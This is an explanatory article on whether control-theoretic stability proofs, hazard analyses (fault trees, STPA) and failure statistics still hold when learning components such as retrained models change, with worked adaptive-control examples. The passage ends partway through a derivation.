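# Control-theoretic safety when components learn or change

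## What does a control-theoretic safety argument assume stays the same?

Control engineering keeps machines and processes behaving as intended by measuring what they do and correcting it. The system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or a chemical process, is called the plant. The controller measures the plant and computes what to do to it. When the two are connected so that each one's output affects the other, they form a closed loop. A thermostat forms a closed loop with a heating system, as cruise control does with a car. In Åström and Murray's textbook (2006), a modern controller senses the plant, compares the reading with the desired behaviour, computes a correction from a model of how the plant responds, and applies it.

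A control-theoretic safety argument rests on a model of the system. Engineers can't fly an aircraft through every possible gust, so they write equations for the aircraft and its controller and use them to prove that deviations stay small. The proof applies to the real aircraft only as long as the equations still describe it. That is a mild assumption for steel, hydraulics and software that nobody changes after certification, but a much stronger one for a learning component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training and may change with further training or experience.

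### One plant, two controllers

Let $x$ be the lean of a balancing machine away from upright, and suppose that

$$x' = x + u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which the lean changes and $u$ is the controller's push. With no push, any lean feeds its own growth. A controller that applies $u = -3x$ turns the equation into $x' = -2x$, whose solution is $x(t) = x(0)e^{-2t}$: after two units of time less than 2% of the lean remains. Engineers call the number $-2$ the pole of the closed loop. Now give the same plant a weaker controller, $u = -0.5x$. The closed loop becomes $x' = 0.5x$, the pole is $+0.5$, and in four units of time the lean grows more than sevenfold. Nothing about the plant differs between the two cases. Stability belongs to the loop, so a change in either half can destroy it.

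Stability means, in Åström and Murray's words, that "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". A stable system can still be unsafe, because it may hit something before it settles. But stability proofs often give a bound of the form $|x(t)| \le m e^{-\lambda t}|x(0)|$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of recovery and $m$, which is at least 1, limits the overshoot before recovery. If $m$ times the largest starting deviation lies inside the safety limit, the system never crosses that limit. The balancing machine under the stronger controller has $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

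A control-theoretic safety argument assumes that the plant and the controller each follow a fixed rule, or a rule that varies within known bounds or on a known schedule. Behaviour can still change under a fixed rule, since $x$ keeps moving even when the equation that governs it stays the same. A component is stationary if its rule stays the same over time and nonstationary if its rule changes.

### Planning for change

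Robust control handles change by bounding it. Suppose the engineer knows the balancing machine only as $x' = ax + u$, with $a$ between 0 and 2. With $u = -3x$, the pole lies between $-3$ and $-1$, so every machine in the range settles, and the engineer doesn't need to know the exact value of $a$. If $a$ rises above 3, the guarantee no longer applies and the machine becomes unstable.

Gain scheduling suits changes that are large but foreseeable. An aircraft responds very differently at low and high speed, and a single fixed controller may not work well at both. Shamma and Athans describe the method in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*. The designer picks operating points across the range, designs a controller for each, and interpolates between the controllers as the measured condition changes. Jet engines, submarines and aircraft have long used gain scheduling.

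Both methods cover what somebody wrote down beforehand. In 2008 Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, built a schedule over 44 combinations of speed and altitude for a simulated X-15, NASA's rocket plane. Thirty seconds into a climb from 50,000 feet they took away 20% of the effectiveness of one control surface. The scheduled controller lost the aircraft, and its commands grew without limit. The schedule had entries for speed and altitude and none for a weakened flap. A robust design might have survived the same fault, but only if an engineer had thought to put a loss of that size inside the bounds. (In the same simulation, adding a part that adjusted its own parameters in flight restored control, so change inside the controller can also be the cure.)

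### Why it is not enough to check every version

One way to handle a component that changes is to check that every version of it gives a stable loop, and infer that the sequence of versions is safe too. This inference holds for the balancing machine because it has only one variable. If the pole stays below some fixed negative number, the lean shrinks at every instant, however fast the pole moves.

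With two variables the reasoning fails. The standard counterexample, due to Markus and Yamabe, is the system $x' = A(t)x$ with

$$A(t) = \begin{bmatrix} -1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\cos^2 t & 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\sin t\cos t \\ -1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\sin t\cos t & -1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\sin^2 t \end{bmatrix}.$$

For a system of several variables the eigenvalues of the matrix do the work of the pole: if all of them have negative real parts and the matrix stays constant, the system settles. Here the eigenvalues are $(-1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/4$ at every instant. Freeze the matrix at any moment and deviations die away at the rate $e^{-t/4}$. Yet the moving system has the solution

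$$x(t) = e^{t/2}(\cos t, -\sin t),$$

as substitution confirms, and this grows about 23-fold with every turn.

The reason is geometrical, as Josić and Rosenbaum explain in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. $A(t)$ is a fixed matrix, $A(0)$, rotated clockwise at one radian per unit of time. If the matrix stands still, a deviation along the horizontal axis first grows, then spirals into directions where it shrinks, and over a full turn it shrinks overall. If the matrix rotates at the pace of the spiral, the directions of growth rotate with the state, so the state never leaves the growth phase that it would pass through only briefly if the matrix stood still.

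Josić and Rosenbaum also show that solutions for this matrix grow if and only if the clockwise rotation speed lies between about 0.29 and 1.71. A system can also fail the frozen check and still be stable. They cite an example by Wu in which one eigenvalue is $+2$ at every instant, yet the moving system settles.

*Gain Scheduling*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, presents a more ordinary case, taken from Shamma and Athans. The plant is a lightly damped oscillator whose resonance frequency depends on a parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the scheduled controller comes from a standard design method. For every constant $\theta$, the loop has good safety margins and the same good step response. But the loop becomes unstable when $\theta$ varies as $\cos 2t$, which tests at constant values would not reveal.

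### When the separate checks do carry over

There is a positive result, and control theorists now treat it as textbook material. Shamma and Athans give it with explicit constants. Suppose that every frozen version satisfies the same bound,

$$|e^{A(\tau)t}| \le m e^{-\lambda t} \quad \text{for all } \tau, t \ge 0,$$

and that the matrix never changes faster than a rate $L$, so that $|A(t) - A(s)| \le L|t - s|$. If

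$$L < \frac{\lambda^2}{4m\ln m},$$

then the moving system is exponentially stable too, though it may recover more slowly than its frozen versions. The total change may be as large as one likes, provided that it comes slowly. The proof chops time into intervals, treats the matrix as constant on each, and shows that recovery within an interval outweighs both the overshoot and the error from pretending that nothing moved. When $m = 1$ there is no overshoot to accumulate, and the variation may be arbitrarily fast, which is why the one-variable machine gave no trouble.

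Shamma and Athans also give a lemma for the opposite case, where the change is fast but small. If the matrix stays within a distance $k$ of a fixed stable one, and $mk < \lambda$, the system settles however quickly the matrix changes. This is the same idea as robust control, applied to many variables. Neither result covers a change that is both large and fast.

The guarantees are also conservative. For the rotating matrix above, $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = \sqrt{7}$, and the Shamma–Athans condition certifies only rotation slower than about 0.004 radians per unit of time. A sharper condition in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems* (Hill and Ilchmann, 2009) raises that to about 0.023. The true threshold is 0.29. An engineer who relied on either condition would rule out many harmless changes, which is usual for conditions that depend only on the speed of a change and not its direction.

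Software usually changes in jumps, when one version replaces another, rather than by gradual drift. *Stability of linear systems with slow and fast time variation and switching*, by Liberzon and Shim, describes a parallel rule for jumps, in which each version must be stable and switches must be far enough apart. If the time between switches is $T$, a deviation is multiplied by at most $me^{-\lambda T}$ over that time, so the loop recovers if $T$ exceeds $(\ln m)/\lambda$. The paper also uses a combined limit on total change per unit of time, which counts both gradual drift and sudden jumps.

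For many machines this is reassuring. An aircraft recovers from a gust in seconds, long before next month's software release, so checking each release separately is nearly enough, leaving aside the moment of the switch itself. Problems arise when a component changes on the same time scale as the plant recovers. The component may change quickly, for example if its behaviour shifts with every input, or the plant may recover slowly, as when a lender retrains a model each quarter but its borrowers take a year to respond.

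The rate $L$ measures how fast the closed loop's dynamics change, but the developer of a learning component usually knows other quantities, such as the number of training steps or the size of a weight update. Without a way to convert these into $L$, nobody can check the condition. Tests of input and output may also miss important differences between controllers. Shamma and Athans point out that two controllers can respond identically at every frozen setting but store their internal state differently, and that this difference alone could determine whether the loop stays stable when the setting changes.

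### How a learning component changes

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts the ways an AI system can keep learning after release into three levels, according to where the adaptation takes place. The paper is mainly about general-purpose systems such as chatbots. In such a system, the weights are the numbers set by training, a session is one continuous exchange, and the context is the record of that exchange that the model takes as input. The paper leaves out retraining for a new release and one-off fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data), because both need a deliberate act each time. A safety argument has to deal with these two kinds of change as well as the three levels.

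| Way of changing | What changes | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Level in Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The weights, possibly all of them | A developer's decision | Until the next release | Outside the scheme |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | A developer's or customer's decision | Until someone replaces the model | Outside the scheme |
| Context | The input history; weights stay fixed | Each turn of use | Until the session ends | In-context |
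| Stored memory | An external store; weights stay fixed | The system writes to the store during use | Across sessions | Storage-based |
| Deployment-time weight updates | Weights or other parameters | Experience in use | Across sessions | Parameter-based |

Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast all three levels with a frozen system, whose distribution of outputs depends only on the present input. They write a learning system's output as a draw from $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is an internal state that holds whatever the system has kept from its past. An update rule changes $z$ after each turn, whereas in a frozen system $z$ stays constant.

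Learning need not break the assumption of a fixed rule. If the update rule is itself fixed and known, the engineer can add $z$ to the list of variables and analyse a larger system that is stationary. Control theorists do this when they use Lyapunov functions (energy-like quantities whose steady fall proves that a system stays bounded) to show that certain controllers remain stable while they learn. A language model with fixed weights and a growing context formally fits the same description, but is hard to analyse this way in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe its state as high-dimensional, with individual dimensions mostly unrelated to features of behaviour, so they propose testing the paths that behaviour takes over time. Retraining is even harder to write down, because its update rule includes a team's decisions about what to do next.

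### Change in the component and change around it

The balancing machine described earlier has its pole at $-2$. If wear or a heavier load raises the plant's own coefficient from 1 to 3.5, the pole moves to $+0.5$. It also moves to $+0.5$ if the plant stays the same and an update cuts the controller's gain from 3 to 0.5. The machine falls over in the same way in both cases, so an observer could not tell from a record of the lean alone which change had happened.

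The remedies for a changing plant and a changing learning component differ, though. Plants change through wear, load and weather. Physics limits how far and how fast they change, and engineers have long experience with those changes. A learning component changes through training or new experience, and no physical law keeps its next update small. But its developer can often freeze it, log its versions or restore an earlier one, which isn't possible with a worn bearing.

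Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish the system's update rule from the environment that supplies its inputs. Either can change while the other stays fixed. For example, a system may learn from inputs whose distribution stays the same, or a frozen system may operate in a changing environment. The harder case arises when the system's outputs influence its later inputs, because users react to what it produced or because it chooses which tool to call next. The system and its environment then change each other, and a bound derived for one while holding the other fixed no longer applies to the two together.

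## What happens to hazard analyses and failure statistics when a component is updated?

A stability proof is only part of a safety argument. Engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, and record how often the system fails. Both kinds of evidence concern particular components, so when a developer replaces one with a newer version, somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

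### Where a fault tree fixes the component

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could produce it. Suppose a vehicle hits an obstacle only if its camera system and its radar system both miss it. The engineer puts the two misses under an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If each system misses one obstacle in 1,000, both miss one in a million. If either failure alone could cause the event, the engineer uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities when they are small. For parts that run continuously, the usual input is a constant failure rate $\lambda$. A working part then has the same chance of failing in the next hour whatever its age, and it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$.

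According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

An update changes the failure rate at the bottom of the tree. If retraining takes the camera's miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the figure at the top doubles, which is easy to calculate once the new rate has been measured. The multiplication itself is less reliable after an update, because it assumes that the two systems miss obstacles independently. Suppose the developer retrains both on the same new data and they acquire the same blind spot, a type of trailer that makes up one obstacle in 10,000. Each system tested alone may still miss about one obstacle in 1,000, but together they now miss at least one in 10,000, a hundred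 times the figure in the tree.

### Where STPA fixes it

Some accidents happen without any component failing. Thomas (2018) gives the example of an Airbus A320 landing accident at Warsaw in September 1993, which killed two people even though the software worked as designed. The software allowed full braking only when there was evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, such as 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, one side touched down first, and the wheels skimmed over the water on the wet runway. Reverse thrust stayed locked out for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway.

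Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built an accident model called STAMP around cases like this. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Each controller, human or automatic, acts on a process model, its internal picture of the state of what it controls, and accidents can happen when that picture is wrong.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive. For every command, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller withholds it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these, including an outdated process model.

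After the Warsaw accident, Airbus lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. An analyst can see that this controller update makes the software register a landing earlier, and knows to check for the opposite mistake of registering a landing while the aircraft is still in the air. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a spacecraft's computer disables the thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft is on the ground.

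A fault tree therefore assumes that a component's failure probability stays fixed, while STPA needs no such probability but assumes a fixed account of how the controller forms its picture of the process and chooses its commands. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes automated systems as having "basically static control algorithms", apart from periodic updates, whereas people change theirs in response to experience and new goals. A learning component is more like a person in this respect.

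Much of an STPA still applies after an update. The list of unsafe commands comes from the control structure, so it holds for any component with the same commands and feedback, however it works internally. But the explanations of why the component might issue those commands can go out of date, and so can the judgement that existing safeguards are good enough. If the update gives the component a new kind of command, the analysts have to redraw the control structure diagram.

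### A million hours without a failure

If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. At a rate of 3 per million hours, the probability of seeing none in a million hours is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in that time with a probability above 95%. So a million failure-free hours support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 3 per million hours, provided that the item and its use stayed the same throughout.

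Now suppose that the million hours came from a fleet of 500 machines running day and night for twelve weeks, and that the developer installed a new version every week. If version $i$ has failure rate $\lambda_i$ and ran for $T_i$ hours, the probability of a clean record is $e^{-\sum \lambda_i T_i}$, and the same reasoning gives

$$\sum_i \lambda_i T_i \le 3.$$

The record still bounds the average failure rate over the twelve versions at 3 per million hours. The bound for the latest version alone is 36 per million hours, because that version contributed only a twelfth of the hours. The record gives no bound for next week's version. A developer who releases weekly will never have the original bound for any version in service, however many hours accumulate in total.

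IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic systems, allows "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so a good record from a slightly different version does not count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) describe this rule in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* and find it too harsh. They concede that small changes can radically reduce reliability, but say that this is rare and that the old record remains relevant, "but a little less so". Their claim that it is rare reflects experience with conventional systems, and they do not address the empirical question of whether it holds for retrained networks.

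The strict rule is also expensive. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) says that repeating substantial operational testing for each new version of a self-driving vehicle seems unaffordable. Testing has limits even for software that never changes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

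### What can carry over from the old version

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant as a compromise. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an assessor starts with a full probability distribution for the failure probability and updates it as test results come in. In the conservative form, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

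*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to software that is replaced by a version "thought to be better". In one example, the assessor is 99% sure the old version fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and has some level of confidence that the new version is no worse. The table gives the new version's worst-case expected failure probability.

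| Failure-free tests of the new version | 90% confident that it is no worse | 99% confident that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Before any testing, the worst case is about one failure in nine demands, because the stated beliefs allow an 11% chance that the new version fails every time. Passing ten tests makes that very unlikely, and passing a thousand brings the worst case close to the old bound, which helps anyone who can run a thousand realistic tests per release. But no amount of testing takes the worst case below 0.001, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow both versions to have exactly that probability of failure.

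Some confidence that the old software was perfect can bring the worst case below that floor. With 50% confidence in perfection and the other beliefs as in the 90% column, 10,000 tests lower it to 0.000037. Such confidence can be reasonable for a small reactor-protection program, but not for learned perception, which "will never be perfect", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

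Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old version's distribution as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better. For one of their distributions, with a mean of about 0.001, this method gives an expected failure probability of 0.000083 after 10,000 clean tests, while the true worst case is 0.000138. The estimate is too low because a terrible system fails its tests quickly, so a clean run rules it out. If the update turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, the same tests are more likely to miss the problem.

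Salako and colleagues found that, at very high reliability, a longer failure-free record for the old version can increase the testing the new version needs. Their assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure probability per run is below one in 100 million, and starts out 90% confident that each version meets a goal of one in 10 billion. Without evidence from an old version, the claim needs 75.5 million failure-free runs. If the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, 460 million failure-free runs of the old version reduce the new testing to about 17 million runs, according to their formula. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the belief makes no difference to the number of runs needed. With 10 billion failure-free runs of the old version, the same formula gives about 112 million new runs, more than with no old version. Such a long record suggests that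 the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor hasn't ruled out that the new version is bad precisely when the old one was very good. Salako and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the stated beliefs, which an assessor with more evidence could fill.

All these results depend on the level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues say this confidence should be based on how often similar fixes in similar projects have reduced reliability. A developer of learned components would need a record of past retrainings that shows how many reduced safety.

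The most recent work, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), criticises the "all-or-nothing" treatment of old evidence and lists model retraining among the changes that raise the problem. However, its worked example moves an unchanged vehicle from winter to summer, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The belief in "no worse" has a measurable basis in the example, since adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

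The remaining option is to build confidence in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) proposes starting with limited operation, so that little is at risk while there is little evidence, and extending it as the safe record grows. An update would return the system to more limited operation, and how far back it goes depends on the same number.

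### Leveson's answer: expect change and watch the assumptions

STAMP allows for systems that change. *Engineering a Safer World* describes most major accidents as the end of a migration towards higher risk, as organisations relax their safeguards under competing pressures. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. For planned changes, she prescribes management of change, a formal procedure in which analysts revisit the STPA before the change goes ahead. For unplanned changes, she proposes recording the assumptions on which the design's safety depends and using leading indicators drawn from the analysis to monitor whether they still hold.

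Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and the procedure called for warming it with ethylbenzene. Designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The warm-up set off a runaway reaction. A protection system, working as designed, closed the path through which the gas could have escaped, and the reactor exploded. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations.

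The case resembles a software update released under the old product name. The catalyst would have looked the same on a diagram of the plant before and after the change. Checking its composition would have revealed the difference, and Leveson recommends that kind of indicator.

A rule for revisiting a hazard analysis also has to be triggered by the right events. NASA's standard for the Space Shuttle required engineers to revisit a hazard only when the design was new or had changed. In its account of the loss of Columbia, *Engineering a Safer World* says that foam strikes on the heat shield were a known hazard, but there was no process for updating the analysis when foam came loose in flight. A component that changes through its context or stored memory might not trigger such a rule, because nobody has altered the design.

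### What must be known about a learned change

Retraining is harder to deal with than the updates at Moerdijk, where one laboratory test would have checked the one property that mattered, and at Warsaw, where the whole update was a single number. The National Academies' report explains why. Safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, but a learned component has no written specification of its function, only a set of training examples. These can never cover every input, so safety depends on the component behaving sensibly between them. Part of this can't be checked before deployment, notably whether the inputs engineers used to test the detection of novel situations resemble the novel situations that will later occur.

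In open environments, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, the report calls for an outer loop that detects novelties, collects data and retrains the component. So the updates that undermine the old evidence may be necessary for safety.

An analyst redoing the analysis after retraining needs to know more than the new average error rate. For an STPA, the analyst needs to know in which situations the component now interprets its surroundings differently, and whether it still meets each assumption that the rest of the design depends on. For a fault tree, the useful facts include whether the component's errors have started to coincide with those of its backup. For the failure statistics, they include how often comparable updates have made performance worse. Developers can measure some of this by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, but only for the inputs included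 in the test.

Designers can't redesign human operators, so Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* recommends using the hazard analysis to identify their worst-case behaviour and designing the rest of the system to withstand it. Where the facts about a learning component are missing, the same approach can work if the rest of the system can withstand the component's worst-case behaviour. The safety argument then can't rely on how well the component usually performs.

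### STPA applied to machine learning

Recent studies have started applying STPA to AI products. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed an assistant that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT, and had a language model draft much of the analysis under human supervision. They listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Some hazards were obvious, such as wrong answers, but they say they would not have thought of others unaided, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured hazard analysis may miss in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

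Hong and colleagues also include the update in the control structure, with data scientists as a controller and changing the language model's version as one of their commands. STPA's standard questions then apply to that command. An upgrade may come too early, before anyone has analysed it properly, or too late, leaving users with poor performance for longer than necessary. In one scenario, the data scientists upgrade too early because they trust the new version's improvements and don't assess how it will interact with the service that supplies the trail data.

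The evidence is still limited. Hong and colleagues based their position paper on a single low-stakes product, designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, and did not test whether the list predicted real problems. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed focused on the model and its development and paid little attention to the other components or the social setting. They identify a hasty upgrade as unsafe but don't provide a way to find out what the new version does differently, which the data scientists would need to know before ordering the upgrade.

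## Can a controller be proved stable while it is still learning?

For some plants, an adaptive controller can be proved stable before it has learned the plant's parameters, even if the designer doesn't know them either. This is possible because the controller adjusts its own parameters during operation by a rule that the designer wrote beforehand. By contrast, an upgrade to a language model comes with no equation for what it changes.

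### The proof for one variable

Take the balancing machine again, $x' = ax + u$, but suppose that $a$ is a constant whose value nobody knows. The engineer describes the desired behaviour with a second equation, the reference model:

$$x_m' = -m x_m + r.$$

Here $r$ is the command and $m > 0$ sets how quickly the model settles (the letter has nothing to do with the overshoot factor used earlier). The controller applies $u = -kx + r$, so the machine obeys $x' = (a-k)x + r$. If $k$ had the value $k^* = a + m$, machine and model would follow the same equation. The engineer can't set $k = k^*$ without knowing $a$, so the controller starts from some guess and corrects it:

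$$k' = g\,e\,x, \qquad e = x - x_m.$$

The tracking error $e$ is the machine's lean $x$ minus the model's lean, and the positive number $g$ sets how fast the controller learns. When the machine leans further than the model on the same side, $e$ and $x$ have the same sign and the gain rises. Engineers call this scheme model reference adaptive control.

Subtracting the model from the machine gives

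$$e' = -me - (k - k^*)x.$$

The first term shrinks the error. The second comes from having the wrong gain and may push either way. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds up both kinds of error, in tracking and in the gain:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}.$$

Its rate of change is $V' = e\,e' + (k-k^*)k'/g$. The product $e\,e'$ equals $-me^2 - (k-k^*)ex$. The update rule makes $k'/g$ equal to $ex$, so the other product is $+(k-k^*)ex$. The two terms that contain the unknown $k^*$ cancel, which leaves

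$$V' = -me^2.$$

So $V$ never rises. The tracking error therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{2V(0)}$, and the gain stays within a fixed distance of $k^*$. If the command is bounded, so are $x_m$, $x$ and $u$. Since $V$ can't fall below zero, the integral of $e^2$ over all time is at most $V(0)/m$. The error also changes at a limited rate, so every return to a given size would add at least a fixed amount to that integral. Because the integral is finite, the error can return to that size only finitely often, and $e$ goes to zero. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) gives the same argument for plants with any number of variables.

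The update rule came from the proof. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an earlier method, the MIT rule, published in 1958. That rule moved the parameter in whatever direction reduced the tracking error, which could make the loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Researchers then chose $V$ first and derived an update that makes it fall.

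### A run with numbers

Let $a = 1$ and $m = 2$, so the ideal gain is 3. The command is to stand upright ($r = 0$, $x_m = 0$). The machine starts with a lean of 1 and no control ($k = 0$), and it learns at speed $g = 1$.

| Time | Lean $x$ | Gain $k$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.62 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.41 | 0.17 |

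At first the lean grows, because the gain is too small to hold the machine. The lean peaks when $k$ passes 1 and then decays. Freezing the controller at any moment before time 0.62 would have produced an unstable loop, so checking each version separately would have rejected a controller that works. This is the opposite of the error in the rotating matrix example.

### What the theorem leaves open

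The gain $k$ in the table settles at 2.41, although the correct value is 3. Once the machine stands upright, $x$ and $e$ are zero and the update stops, so the controller never identifies $a$. If the command held a steady lean, $k$ would eventually reach 3, because only the correct gain reproduces the model's lean. With more unknown parameters, the signals have to vary more, a condition known as persistent excitation.

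Annaswamy and Fradkov count this as a strength of the method, since good tracking doesn't depend on learning the right parameters. They also say the method can assure "safe behavior" before learning is complete. That is true only if the error bound lies inside the safety limit, and it may not. With $g = 0.01$ instead of 1, the same machine reaches a lean of 10 before it recovers, even though the theorem still holds.

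Given a range for $a$, an engineer can calculate a bound on the lean before switching the machine on. For the run in the table, the bound $\sqrt{2V(0)}$ is about 3.2, and the true peak is 1.41. For the slow learner, the bound is about 30 and the true peak is 10. If the machine can survive a lean as large as the bound, the stability proof is also a safety proof. Faster learning lowers the bound. With $g = 100$, the lean hardly rises above its starting value, but the gain ends up at 11. Nguyen warns in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* that learning this fast can set off high-frequency oscillations, which may excite parts of the aircraft that the model leaves out.

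The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Suppose the command is a steady lean of 1 and the gain starts at 100, far too high. The controller then holds the machine almost upright, and because the update is proportional to $x$, the gain changes very slowly. With $m = 2$ and $g = 1$, it needs roughly 1,900 units of time to fall to 51, while the reference model settles in two or three. Jenkins and colleagues prove that, in general, recovery can be made arbitrarily slow by the choice of starting gain, so no single exponential rate covers all starting points. A system with such a rate would settle near its target even under a steady small disturbance. Without one, this isn't guaranteed, and Annaswamy and Fradkov describe cases in which a bounded disturbance makes the gain drift without limit.

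Finally, the designer must know some things about the plant, including the direction in which the control acts. Suppose somebody has wired the motor backwards, so that the machine obeys $x' = x - u$. As the lean grows, the controller raises its gain, which makes the lean grow faster. From the same starting point as in the table, the solution is $x = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1. Without control, the lean would have grown only 2.7-fold by then. Annaswamy and Fradkov list the other requirements. Some fixed gain must exist that makes the plant match the model, and the controller must measure every state variable. If it can't, the designer must know more about the plant's structure. Theorists have relaxed several of these conditions, including the one about direction, but the resulting controllers are sometimes less robust.

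### When the plant drifts

So far $a$ has been unknown but constant. If it changes over time, so does the ideal gain $k^* = a + m$, and differentiating $V$ now gives

$$V' = -me^2 - \frac{(k-k^*)\,a'}{g}.$$

Nonstationarity enters the proof through this extra term, which can be positive or negative. In the table's final state, the gain is 0.59 below its ideal value. If $a$ then rises, the ideal gain moves further away and $V$ increases, even though the tracking error is zero. If $a$ falls instead, the gap narrows and $V$ decreases.

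*Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Parameter Systems with Asymptotic Tracking* (Patil, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the same one-variable plant to explain why a better-designed update can't cancel the term. Cancelling it would require information about whether the current gain is too high or too low, and a controller with that information would have little need to learn.

If the drift has a known limit, much of the result still holds. Suppose that $a$ never changes faster than $d$, and that the engineer confines $k$ to an interval of width $K$ that contains every possible $k^*$. The extra term is then at most $Kd/g$, so $V$ falls whenever $e^2$ exceeds $Kd/(mg)$. The long-run average of $e^2$ can't exceed that figure either. For example, if $a$ varies between 0 and 10 at no more than 0.01 per unit of time, with $m = 2$ and $g = 1$, the long-run root-mean-square error is at most 0.22. But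 the same argument only rules out momentary errors larger than about 10. A safety case must therefore deal with rare large errors, which a small average error doesn't rule out.

The designer can add a leak that pulls the gain towards zero, instead of confining the gain. This adds a negative term in $(k-k^*)^2$ to $V'$, so $V$ falls whenever either error is large. Because the leak never stops, the controller generally loses exact tracking, even when $a$ is constant.

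Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Systems*, prove that errors stay bounded when parameters drift, for a broad class of adaptive controllers. When the signals vary enough, the errors approach a region, and the bound on its size grows with the fastest permitted drift. Their F-16 simulation held the unknown parameters constant, so only the proof supports the result on drift. The proof for Jang and colleagues' X-15 controller contains the same extra term and gives a tracking error of the same order as the changes in speed and altitude.

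Patil and colleagues recover zero tracking error even when the parameters drift. Their update rule includes a term that switches with the sign of the error and is strong enough to overpower the worst drift. To choose the term's strength, the designer must know bounds on the parameters, on how fast they change and on how fast that rate changes.

Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of $V$ and not from the machine. When the task is only to stay upright, one can measure the gain against a fixed number $\ell$ instead of the moving target $k^*$:

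$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-\ell)^2}{2g}, \qquad V' = -(\ell - a)\,e^2.$$

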